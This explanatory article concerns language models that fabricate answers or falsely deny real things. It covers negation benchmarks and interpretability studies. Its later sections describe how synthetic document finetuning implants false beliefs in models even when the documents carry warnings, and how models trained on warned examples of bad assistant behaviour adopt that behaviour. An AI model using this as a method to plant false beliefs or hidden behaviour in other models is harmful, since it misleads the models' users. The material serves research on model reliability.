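# Teaching language models to say that something is impossible, does not exist or never happened

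## What a negative answer claims and what can justify it

A language model is a neural network that writes answers to questions by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Some questions have no answer of the kind the user expects. For example, a user might ask for the date of an event that never happened or a solution to equations that have none. The correct reply is then a *negative claim*, an assertion that something does not exist, did not happen or cannot be done. Language models often invent a date or solution instead. They also deny things that are real.

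Developers train these models in stages. *Pretraining* adjusts the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. *Finetuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, and a person, a program or another model gives each one a numerical score, called the *reward*. Training then makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. None of these stages includes a check that the thing in a question exists unless the developer adds one, and to do that the developer has to know what a negative answer claims and what would justify it.

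### Five replies to one question

Suppose a user makes up a town called Tarnholt and a Kite Festival held there, then asks what year the first festival took place. The question has a *false premise*, meaning that it assumes something untrue, in this case that the festival exists. A model could reply in at least five ways.

- "In 1974." The speaker asserts that the festival exists, that it had a first year and that the year was 1974.
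- "I don't know." The speaker asserts something about their own knowledge and nothing about Tarnholt.
- "I find no record of it." The speaker asserts that a search took place and turned up nothing.
- "There is no such festival." The speaker asserts something about the world. A single kite festival in Tarnholt would make it false, however carefully the speaker had looked.
- "There could not be such a festival." The speaker asserts that logic, mathematics or some physical assumption rules the festival out.

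"I don't know" is an *abstention*, a reply that withholds an answer. It is true here, and it still misleads a little, because the user can go away thinking that there is a year to look up somewhere else. "I find no record of it" looks like the modest choice, but a model with no access to documents has nothing to search, and if it produces that sentence anyway, the sentence is false. (Read loosely, as "nothing comes to mind", it is an abstention again.)

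"There is no such festival" is a *nonexistence claim*, a negative claim about how the world happens to be. "There could not be such a festival" is an *impossibility claim*. It is false of a kite festival in Tarnholt, since nothing in logic or physics stops a town from flying kites once a year. It would be true of a festival held every 30 February in the Gregorian calendar. The speaker has to name the calendar because Sweden, which was using its own calendar at the time, had a 30 February in 1712.

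*Fabrication* is giving an answer, such as "In 1974", when the model should have made a negative claim or abstained. *False denial* is calling something nonexistent or impossible when it is real or possible. A model that said no festival exists would never fabricate a festival's date, but it would also deny that Rio de Janeiro has a carnival. It would be right about Tarnholt only by accident, and a developer who rewarded it for that answer would reinforce the habit that makes it wrong about Rio. A negative answer therefore needs to be justified as well as true.

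### One example against every case

A single example with property P, called a *witness*, is enough to prove that something has P ($\exists x\,P(x)$). The claim that nothing has P ($\forall x\,\neg P(x)$) covers every case, so examining a thousand cases without finding P provides some evidence for it but doesn't prove it, unless there are only a thousand cases.

In October 2026, a single algorithm overturned a negative claim that had stood in computer science for 27 years. The claim concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. It implies that no substantially faster algorithm exists, and researchers derived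 many other hardness results from it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the algorithm that overturned it. OpenAI published this algorithm, whose running time has an exponent of order $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which grows more slowly than $cn$ for every $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within days. Fortnow points out that the results that rested on the hypothesis are not thereby false. They have lost their support, and a model that reports on them has to distinguish unsupported results from false ones.

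A single argument can prove a claim about every case. A *certificate* is a checkable argument or computation that proves a negative claim. Some certificates are short. For example, the factorization 8,633 = 89 × 97 proves that 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 88, and the reader only has to check the multiplication and that 89 and 97 are prime, rather than test all 87 candidates.

A finite certificate can even cover infinitely many cases. Mathematicians ask how few colours are enough to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The claim that seven are enough is an existence claim, with an explicit colouring as its witness, whereas the claim that four are not enough is about every possible four-colouring of the plane. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, recounts how Aubrey de Grey proved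 the second claim in 2018 with a set of 1,581 points, which Jaan Parts later cut to 509. Four colours are not enough for those points under the rule, so they are not enough for the whole plane, which contains them.

A certificate need not be a long list of checked cases. OpenAI's 2026 proof that no five-colouring exists first shows that if there were one, there would also be one meeting a regularity condition (weak measurability). It then shows that no five-colouring meets that condition. Gasarch at first assumed, wrongly, that the proof came from a clever search for a larger set of points.

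A certificate justifies only the claim it proves. The permanent of a square table of numbers is found by multiplying one entry from each row, no two from the same column, and adding up the products over all such choices. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, 2026) explains a computer-checked proof from Anthropic that no small algebraic circuit, meaning a computation that uses only additions and multiplications, can compute the permanent of large tables. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, and it is still unknown whether one can compute the permanent quickly. The claim that no fast program can do so is a conjecture, and a model that cited this proof as establishing it would be overclaiming in a way that few users could catch.

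### Why "yes" is easier to check than "no"

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the asymmetry exact. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If such a group exists, a list of its members is a witness, which a program can confirm by looking up 44,850 pairs. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a witness whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (like $n^2$, not $2^n$) and which a program can check in polynomial time. The definition does not require a short witness for "no". The class coNP consists of the problems where every "no" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and nobody knows whether it contains every NP problem. The obvious certificate that no group of 300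 mutual friends exists is a list of every possible group of 300 users, with a pair in each who are not friends. That list is far too long to write down, and nobody knows a general way to construct a short certificate.

Some problems do have short proofs for both yes and no answers. For example, the list of a number's prime factors settles whether it has a factor below some limit, as it did for 8,633. *Proof complexity, informally* explains how Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow approached the question for NP as a whole. They asked whether any proof system gives a short proof of every tautology, that is, every formula that is true under all assignments. If no system does, then NP and coNP differ, and so P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose witnesses are easy to check have no fast method of solution. The P versus NP question has the same asymmetry. A single fast algorithm for the friends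 problem would prove P = NP, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including, as Fortnow remarks, every possible setting of a neural network's weights. In December 2026 Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

The new 3-SAT algorithm counts satisfying assignments, so a step-by-step record of a run that ends in zero proves that there are none. This record is much shorter than $2^{cn}$ steps but still much longer than any polynomial. A trainer can therefore check a "yes" to this kind of problem quickly but cannot count on checking a "no" quickly, which is a good reason to start from problems whose construction supplies the certificate.

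### What a gap in a record means

No such proof is available for the Tarnholt Kite Festival. The evidence is what records contain and omit, and what an omission means depends on the record.

A traveller who finds no 3 a.m. flight to Oslo in an airline's timetable can conclude that the airline has no such flight, because the timetable lists all its scheduled flights. This inference relies on the *closed-world assumption* that whatever a record leaves out is false. But a reader who finds no encyclopedia article about a village festival cannot conclude that the festival does not exist, because editors leave out most village festivals. The *open-world assumption*, which treats whatever a record leaves out as unknown, fits this case.

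Whether to assume a list is complete depends on the list, and a single source can contain both complete and incomplete ones. An encyclopedia has a complete table of French presidents but omits some French villages. The timetable is complete for one airline in one season but doesn't cover charter flights.

Some software has the closed-world assumption built in. Prolog, a programming language for logical inference, treats a statement as false when a search for a proof of it fails. Careless use of the assumption can produce a contradiction. Suppose a record lists a festival as taking place in May or June, without specifying which. Closed-world reasoning denies that the festival is in May, because the record doesn't establish that it is, and denies that it is in June for the same reason. Together, these denials contradict the record.

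People apply the closed-world assumption to their own memories. Someone asked about brothers can answer "I have none" at once, without checking any document, because they would know about a brother. A language model could similarly deny that two particular large countries fought a war in the last century, because its pretraining documents would have been full of it. It would have less reason to deny that a village held a kite festival, which could easily have left no trace in those documents. In both cases, the justification for a negative answer depends on how likely evidence would have been to turn up if the thing were real.

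### How much a failed search shows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a number. Let $p$ be the probability, before any search, that the festival exists. Let $s$ be the probability that the search would find it if it did. A search can come back empty in two ways. Either the festival exists and the search missed it, with probability $p(1-s)$, or there is no festival to find, with probability $1-p$. The probability that the festival exists after all, given an empty search, is the share of the total that belongs to the missed festival:

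$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and a good search, $s = 0.9$, this gives 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. With a poor search, $s = 0.5$, it gives 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. A model that always replied "there is no such festival" in such cases would make a false denial about once in 24 replies after the good search, and more than once in six after the poor one.

| Probability before the search | After an empty search, $s = 0.5$ | $s = 0.9$ | $s = 0.99$ |
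|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

A developer worried about fabrication might overlook the bottom row. If nine in ten of the festivals that users ask about are real, and a search that finds 90% of real festivals returns nothing, the festival is still about as likely to exist as not. It is then fair to reply "I find no record of it" but not to flatly deny that the festival exists.

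The philosopher Elliott Sober measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. A search has probability $1-s$ of coming back empty if the festival exists and is certain to come back empty if it doesn't, so the ratio is $1-s$. An empty search therefore reduces the odds that the festival exists to a tenth of what they were if $s = 0.9$, and leaves them unchanged if $s = 0$. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is correct only if the search had no chance of success, as when someone looks for small fish with a wide-meshed net.

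The formula assumes that a search never "finds" a festival that does not exist. A web page on which another model had invented the Tarnholt Kite Festival would break that assumption. Two independent searches with $s = 0.5$ lower the probability that the festival exists from 0.3 to about 0.10, but a second query to the same index, in the same language, may add almost nothing. The value of $s$ is also an estimate. It is high for a large recent event with a website and press coverage, and low for a 1950s parish event that nobody wrote up.

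In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes the view that absence counts as evidence because people expected to find something. Brewer objects that researchers who study the deep past seldom have a high expectation of finding anything, yet regularly argue from absence. Brewer thinks they are justified because doing so gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. The formula accounts for part of this, since even $s = 0.1$ lowers a probability of 0.3 to 0.28. The rest concerns which ideas are worth pursuing, and a geologist can reasonably spend a season on a hypothesis at those odds. But a model that tells a user "there is no such festival" is making a factual claim, and if the probability that the festival exists is 0.28, the model would be wrong more than one time in four.

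## How well models understand the word "not"

A model that confused "there is a festival" with "there is no festival" could not reliably deny anything, however good its evidence. Early language models did confuse such sentences. If current models still do, a developer who wants justified negative answers first has to teach them what "not" means.

### Tests from 2020 to 2023

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2020) and *Negated and misprimed probes for pretrained language models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020) tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. BERT gave "bird" a high score as the ending of both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Kassner and Schütze likewise found that "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" both led to "fly".

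Truong and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. According to a summary by Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, increasing model size either did not help or made models even less sensitive to negation, and only finetuning on instructions helped. García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a dataset*, built a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues. Finetuning improved the models' scores but did not fully solve the problem.

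*Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* (Varshney, Raj and colleagues, 2025) connects negation with fabrication more directly. LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2 fabricated considerably on four tasks, including completing a text with a false premise. All three models are several generations old.

### Why a model can register "not" and still answer wrongly

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, units called *attention heads* carry information from earlier words to later ones, and other units then transform it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked inside six models that anyone can download. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differ only by a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair came with two candidate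 answers, one right for each prompt. The model passed if it scored the right one higher, so guessing would get 50%.

They also measured *sensitivity*, the share of pairs in which adding "not" moved the scores towards the correct answer to the negated prompt, even if that answer still did not score highest.

| Model | Correct without "not" (%) | Correct with "not" (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Correct with "not", late attention disabled (%) |
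|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

"Not" nearly always shifted the models' predictions in the right direction, but about half the time the shift was too small. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to attention heads in the middle and late layers. These heads promote words that usually accompany the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian", regardless of the "not". The last column shows the results when the researchers disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that the last word of the prompt could draw only on itself and an empty marker at the start. They report the best layer for each model, so the gain might be smaller on new prompts.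 The models still failed on about a third of the negated prompts, so the shortcut is not the whole explanation.

The researchers considered two ways a model might reach a correct answer. In *suppression*, the model brings up animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. In *construction*, it first forms an internal representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of animals such as mammals. To distinguish the two in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the researchers identified the words that the attention layers' output promoted or demoted most. For more than 80% of the prompts, the promoted words included one related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30%, the demoted words included one related to the concept being negated. The models therefore use both mechanisms, and construction appears to contribute more.

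Construction works only when there is an alternative to construct, as there is in every prompt in this set. The sentence "There is no kite festival in Tarnholt" leaves no alternative to name, so the experiment explains how a model picks a different word but not how it denies that there is anything to pick.

### Repeating the original answer

Newer models also fail tests of this kind. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks of facts, logic puzzles and images, making 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions. One negated question was "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the eight models tested had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one 37–71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6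 Luna in 52%. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city.

In the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when it had to exclude it. A person who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by contrast, should find it easier to avoid saying "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues explain the models' behaviour with a mechanism they found in four of them. Negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens others that steer the output towards a city, and activates units that promote a default replacement, such as "Paris". The default depends on the category and hardly at all on the answer to be excluded. The process fails if the weakening is too slight or if the default happens to be the original answer. In failed cases the same changes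 were present but smaller. One head's attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed.

Yoon and colleagues place the weakness in the process itself, which differs somewhat from Zhou and colleagues' explanation that a separate shortcut overrides a working process. Both explanations could be true, and in both the model has registered the "not".

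Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one of the six benchmarks, using a target that required a larger shift in scores where the model had been more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on that benchmark and from 47% to 85% on the other five, while the average score on general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Ordinary finetuning on example answers changed about as many answers but taught the model a few stock replacements. When the original answer was already the model's usual replacement, the model changed it less often after ordinary finetuning (19% of cases) than before (34%). Finetuning on denials may similarly teach a stock reply.

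"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question because it has countless correct answers and hardly anyone would ask it. Yoon and colleagues removed about 17% of their draft questions, mostly because the negation did more than reverse the original question ("never", for example, can add a reference to time). They deliberately kept questions that were merely unusual. A model that replies "Madrid" may have assumed the "not" was a mistake, so the 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 is not purely a rate of misreading.

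### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negation can affect a model's accuracy even when the logic stays the same. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short arguments about what is probable, possible or certain, each followed by a yes-or-no question. For example, a prompt might state that Savir must be at the party and then ask "Is it incorrect that Savir will probably be there?" or "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" The benchmark counts "no" as the right answer to both. Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% when the negation was a prefix ("incorrect", "invalid") and 33.6% when it was the word "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

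A model that could not interpret "not" would have to guess and would score about 50%, so a model that scored 17.5% was consistently answering a different question. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" invites agreement, and "yes" means that the statement is correct. Hasan and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity confused the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers fit that explanation, since its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. The explanation may be incomplete, because "Is it not probable that...?" could also invite agreement, yet accuracy was 56.5% on that wording and 29.2% on "Does it not follow that...?"

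The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the results cover quick answers. Many of those answers had little to do with negation. To detect models that favour "yes" or "no", Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and only ten did when all negated questions were left out.

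### Following a stated meaning of "not"

The ambiguity disappears if the prompt defines "not". Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models could follow four definitions from logic programming, including the closed-world rule that Prolog uses. The definitions give different answers when rules refer to each other in a circle. Suppose Anna is on duty if Ben is not, Ben is on duty if Anna is not, and nothing else is known. There are two consistent accounts, one with Anna on duty and one with Ben.

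- If a statement needs to hold in only one consistent account, Anna is on duty.
- If it has to hold in every consistent account, she is not.
- A third definition allows the value "undefined" and assigns it here.
- Prolog's search goes round the circle and never finishes.

Bao and colleagues generated 120 longer sets of rules, computed the right answers with logic solvers and put the rules into words. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four definitions. An older reasoning model, o4-mini, had trouble mainly with "undefined", where it scored 81%. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the definition, and more than half of the reorderings of the rules changed their answers. The perfect scores show that the stronger models can apply "not" exactly, but the main test used artificial rules at a single level of complexity, so it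 doesn't show where these models would begin to fail. Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated its original answer in 40% of the cases that Yoon and colleagues counted, so those repetitions can't come from a general inability to process negation.

Small models can struggle with the more basic step of identifying which words a negation covers. "The festival did not take place in May" denies the date but not that the festival took place. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) gave two small models ten worked examples and then asked them to mark the covered words in new sentences. Qwen3-4B succeeded 76% of the time when it had to copy out the words, 33% when it had to give only the last of them, and never when it had to write a string of zeros and ones. The results vary so much by output format that the test measures skill with the format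 as well as understanding of negation.

### Impossible and merely unlikely

To say correctly that something is impossible, a model must also distinguish impossible events from very unlikely ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that *base models*, which have had only pretraining, assign to sentences of each kind. In one pair, an explorer gives a car a parking ticket, which is odd but possible, or the brake does, which is impossible, though "brake" is more closely related to cars. On English pairs of this type, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least about half the time. In the Pythia family, accuracy never rose above chance at any size, from 14 million to 12 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a network), or at any stage of training.

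The same models did much better when the possible sentence described something typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the probabilities partly reflect how typical an event is and how closely its words are related. But a sentence's probability is an estimate of what people write, and people write about brakes and cars more often than about explorers and parking tickets. A model could assign these probabilities and still answer correctly when asked whether a brake can issue a ticket, but the researchers did not test this. They also covered only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless object does something that requires a living agent, with 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs per comparison.

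Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction inside the models instead. They used four categories, illustrated by chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense). *Shades of Zero* (2025) had found that people distinguish the impossible from the inconceivable even though they rate both as having almost no chance of happening. For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of matched sentences. They subtracted one state from the other and averaged the differences to get a direction $\bar v$. Given a new pair with states $r_1$ and $r_2$, they classified the sentences by whether $r_1 \cdot \bar v$ or $r_2 \cdot \bar v$ was larger.

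In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. It also did better on adversarial pairs, including some from the source that Michaelov and colleagues had used for English. Lepori and colleagues class a brake that gives out a ticket as inconceivable rather than impossible. The distinction between improbable and impossible was the last to emerge as models grew and trained. A model that scores poorly on sentence probabilities may therefore still represent the distinction. Even if a direction in its internal state encodes the distinction, the model may not use it when a user asks for something impossible.

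### Looking for impossibility itself

The statement "Tarnholt has a kite festival" is false but not impossible, and a model would ideally represent falsehood and impossibility separately. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents contradictions and paradoxes. The model labeled 85 statements as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined, and got 55% right. The statements were built from 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The model labeled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent ones, an error close to a false denial.

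Lee then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to separate the coherent statements from the rest. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 0.79. The model's own labels, sorted into the same two groups, scored 0.67, and classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54. The model's internal state seems to carry more information about coherence than its answers do. The comparison cannot separate impossibility from falsehood because it includes no group of coherent but false statements. Lee also notes that every coherent statement was written as a control, so the probe may have detected some other feature of the controls.

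Probes often detect the wrong property. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which probes for truth instead detected whether a statement was affirmative or negated. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but differences in prompt format explained all of the separation. A convincing search for an impossibility direction would need true, false and impossible statements in matched wording, each in both affirmative and negated form.

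### How much misreading explains

The question "What year did the first Tarnholt Kite Festival take place?" contains no "not", so a model that understood every negation perfectly could still make up an answer such as "In 1974". Misreading a negation can cause a fabrication only if one is present, for example in a retrieved statement that the town never held a festival, in an instruction not to guess, or in the model's own reasoning.

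Misreading "not" probably explains only a small part of why the strongest models tested in 2026 fabricate answers. These models apply "not" without error when the prompt defines it, and they do worst on questions that are bizarre or ambiguous in English. Misreading could explain more in small open models and in models that answer without reasoning first. None of these experiments directly measured the share of fabricated answers caused by misreading, which would require collecting such answers and finding the cause of each.

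A developer can run a rough version of that check by taking the questions on which a model fabricates, adding a passage that plainly states that the thing, such as a festival, does not exist, and asking again. If the model still supplies a date for the festival, it may have misread the denial, or understood it and answered anyway. Asking "Does the passage say that the festival exists?" helps distinguish these cases, and it avoids the "Is it not...?" form that misled the models in the study by Hasan and colleagues. If the model gets both questions right once it has the passage, it can read a denial, and more training on the word "not" is unlikely to stop it from inventing festivals.

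## What models learn from texts that deny a claim

A developer could try to teach a model that something never happened by training it on documents that tell the story and warn that it is false. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested this approach in *Negation Neglect* (2026). The models they trained learned the stories, and the warnings had little effect.

### Warnings around a false story

The experiments used *synthetic document finetuning*. A developer has one language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and forum threads, that treat a claim as true, and then trains another model to predict their text, as in pretraining. Slocum, Minder and colleagues showed in *Believe It or Not* (2025) that a model trained this way can use a false fact in practical tasks and defend it when challenged. They also noticed that a disclaimer at the start of each document did little to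 prevent this, so Mayne and colleagues tried much stronger disclaimers.

The researchers made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook and that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. For each claim, they produced about 10,000 documents that presented it as true. They added several sentences before and after each document, saying that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, for each claim and asked it 50 questions of four kinds, some of which tested whether the model merely repeated the claim. The *belief rate* is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

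| What the model received | Belief rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4 |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6 |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3 |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9 |
| Training on documents that denied the claim within the sentence | 0 and 7 (two claims) |

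The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four points. The model could interpret them, since it rejected most of the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model also learned the claims despite the warnings. The smaller Qwen model's belief rate still rose from 12% to above 97% when the documents instead labelled a claim as fiction or gave it a 3% probability of being true.

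Penman (2026) got a similar result with Qwen3-8B in *Epistemic Goggles*. After training on documents with warnings, the model identified the stories as fictional only about 9% of the time. On the Sheeran story, it rejected the claim in 22% of answers, the same rate as after training without warnings. All these models are weaker than the best available in late 2026, but greater size alone may not solve the problem. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, accepted false facts from documents at least as readily as smaller ones.

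Two changes to the documents reduced belief in the claims. Adding what really happened, such as Noah Lyles winning the race, cut the belief rate to 39.9%, though the rate stayed higher for more plausible claims. Writing new documents that denied the claim within the sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win") nearly eliminated the belief. However, the researchers tried this on only two claims, and the new documents also discussed the claim as a myth throughout, so the position of the denial was not the only difference from the originals.

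Warnings can also fail when the documents show behaviour instead of facts. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that the model should not respond this way. The model adopted the behaviour at a rate comparable to when it was trained without warnings, although some other models did not. A developer who trains a model on invented festival dates labelled "do not answer like this" could therefore teach it to fabricate.

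### Why the warning has so little effect

A vehement denial can be a reason to take a claim slightly more seriously, because it suggests that somebody has been making it. But this doesn't explain why models learn different things from "The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win", which carry the same information. A reader who updated their beliefs correctly would treat the two sentences alike, so the difference must come from how training works.

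Training reduces the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next piece of text. A model could predict the documents well either by representing Sheeran as the winner everywhere or by reproducing the story after a warning and denying it everywhere else. Mayne and colleagues used the Vesuvius claim and the smaller Qwen model to check whether a model could do the second at all.

First the researchers trained the model on documents with repeated warnings, together with its own earlier answers to 150 questions about the claim. None of those answers had affirmed the claim. The loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the extra answers, so the model had learned to predict the documents just as well while still denying the eruption. When they then continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate quickly rose.

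They conclude that training is biased towards representing the claim as true, and that a solution which denies it is unstable. They call this a partial explanation because it doesn't explain where the bias comes from. Part of the cause may be that nothing in the documents penalizes the simpler solution, which is to represent the claim as true. Every text about the eruption describes it as real after the warning, and without the extra answers, no training example requires the model to deny it.

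Penman suggests that the story might outweigh the warning because it is longer. Length can't be the whole reason, because the repeated warnings took up much more of each document and still failed.

Even when a denial is in the same sentence as the claim, training can teach a model to associate the subject with what is denied. The 7% belief rate came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. After training on documents that said Holloway was not a dentist, the model denied the claim in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. The rate fell to 1.6% when the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the loss, so repetition had apparently linked the name to the profession. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two base models. The direction in their internal states that separated true statements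 from false ones tracked whether a city and a country belonged together, regardless of a "not" in the sentence.

### Whether pretraining works the same way

The best reason to doubt that negation neglect extends to pretraining is that models describe Harry Potter as fictional, even though their training data includes a great deal of text that describes his adventures as if they happened. If labels marking text as fiction never affected what models learn, they should describe him as real.

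Mayne and colleagues reply that many documents state within the sentence that Harry Potter is the hero of a book series, and that models do learn from denials of that kind. In an unpublished run, they mixed equal numbers of documents that asserted a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence. One of them recalled that the belief rate for the more outlandish claims ended near zero. Pretraining data also mixes false stories with accurate reports of the same event. A model that predicted "Sheeran" as the winner in every context would do badly on the accurate reports, so training would push it to distinguish the contexts. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

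Other critics questioned the training method. The researchers used *adapters*, small sets of added parameters that leave the original network unchanged, and an adapter might change a model's output without changing much of its stored knowledge. The results held across several adapter sizes, but the researchers did not train whole networks. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, could matter too. A lower rate, with the documents spread among varied text, would be closer to pretraining, and Mayne and colleagues agreed that this was worth trying.

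In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained every parameter of a base model, Qwen3-14B, on synthetic documents mixed with ordinary text, and then trained it to follow instructions. The finished model gave invented entities from the documents at least a 94% probability of being real, against 53% for a comparison model not trained on the documents. So training on documents can make a model accept falsehoods without an adapter, and the effect can survive later training. But these documents carried no warnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained this way would ignore warnings.

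Retracted scientific papers are a possible example from real training data, because publishers often leave them online with a retraction notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models without web access about 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models denied the retraction in 82–88% of cases. They falsely claimed a retraction in only about 0.1% of answers about papers in good standing.

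Negation neglect is only one possible cause. The training data may have included copies from before the retraction. The models also often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may have searched the prompt instead of using what they had learned. In their own rough trials, Mayne and colleagues found that models stated a retracted paper's conclusions as fact but acknowledged the retraction when asked about the paper itself.

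### Damage to the line between real and invented

Synthetic documents can also make a model more likely to believe in things that the documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues measured this by asking models whether people, companies and products were real or fictional. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% probability of being real before document finetuning and 55% afterwards, although the documents were about the behaviour of AI models. Made-up names also became more believable. A model with this problem would be more likely to treat the Tarnholt Kite Festival as real, whatever its training documents had said about festivals.

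The damage depends on when the model is trained on the documents. The model trained on them before its instruction training rated made-up names only about 5 points more likely to be real than the comparison model did. Developers who can't repeat instruction training can use what Nutter and colleagues call *grafting*, which takes less compute. They train an adapter on the base model and then add it to the finished model. In Nutter and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-14B with five of the claims from *Negation Neglect*, grafting avoided 73% of the drift on made-up names that ordinary document finetuning caused, but the belief rate in the claims was somewhat lower (82% against 93%). A developer who wants to teach denials would have to check that grafting transfers them as well as it transfers these claims.

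### Looking for a label that works

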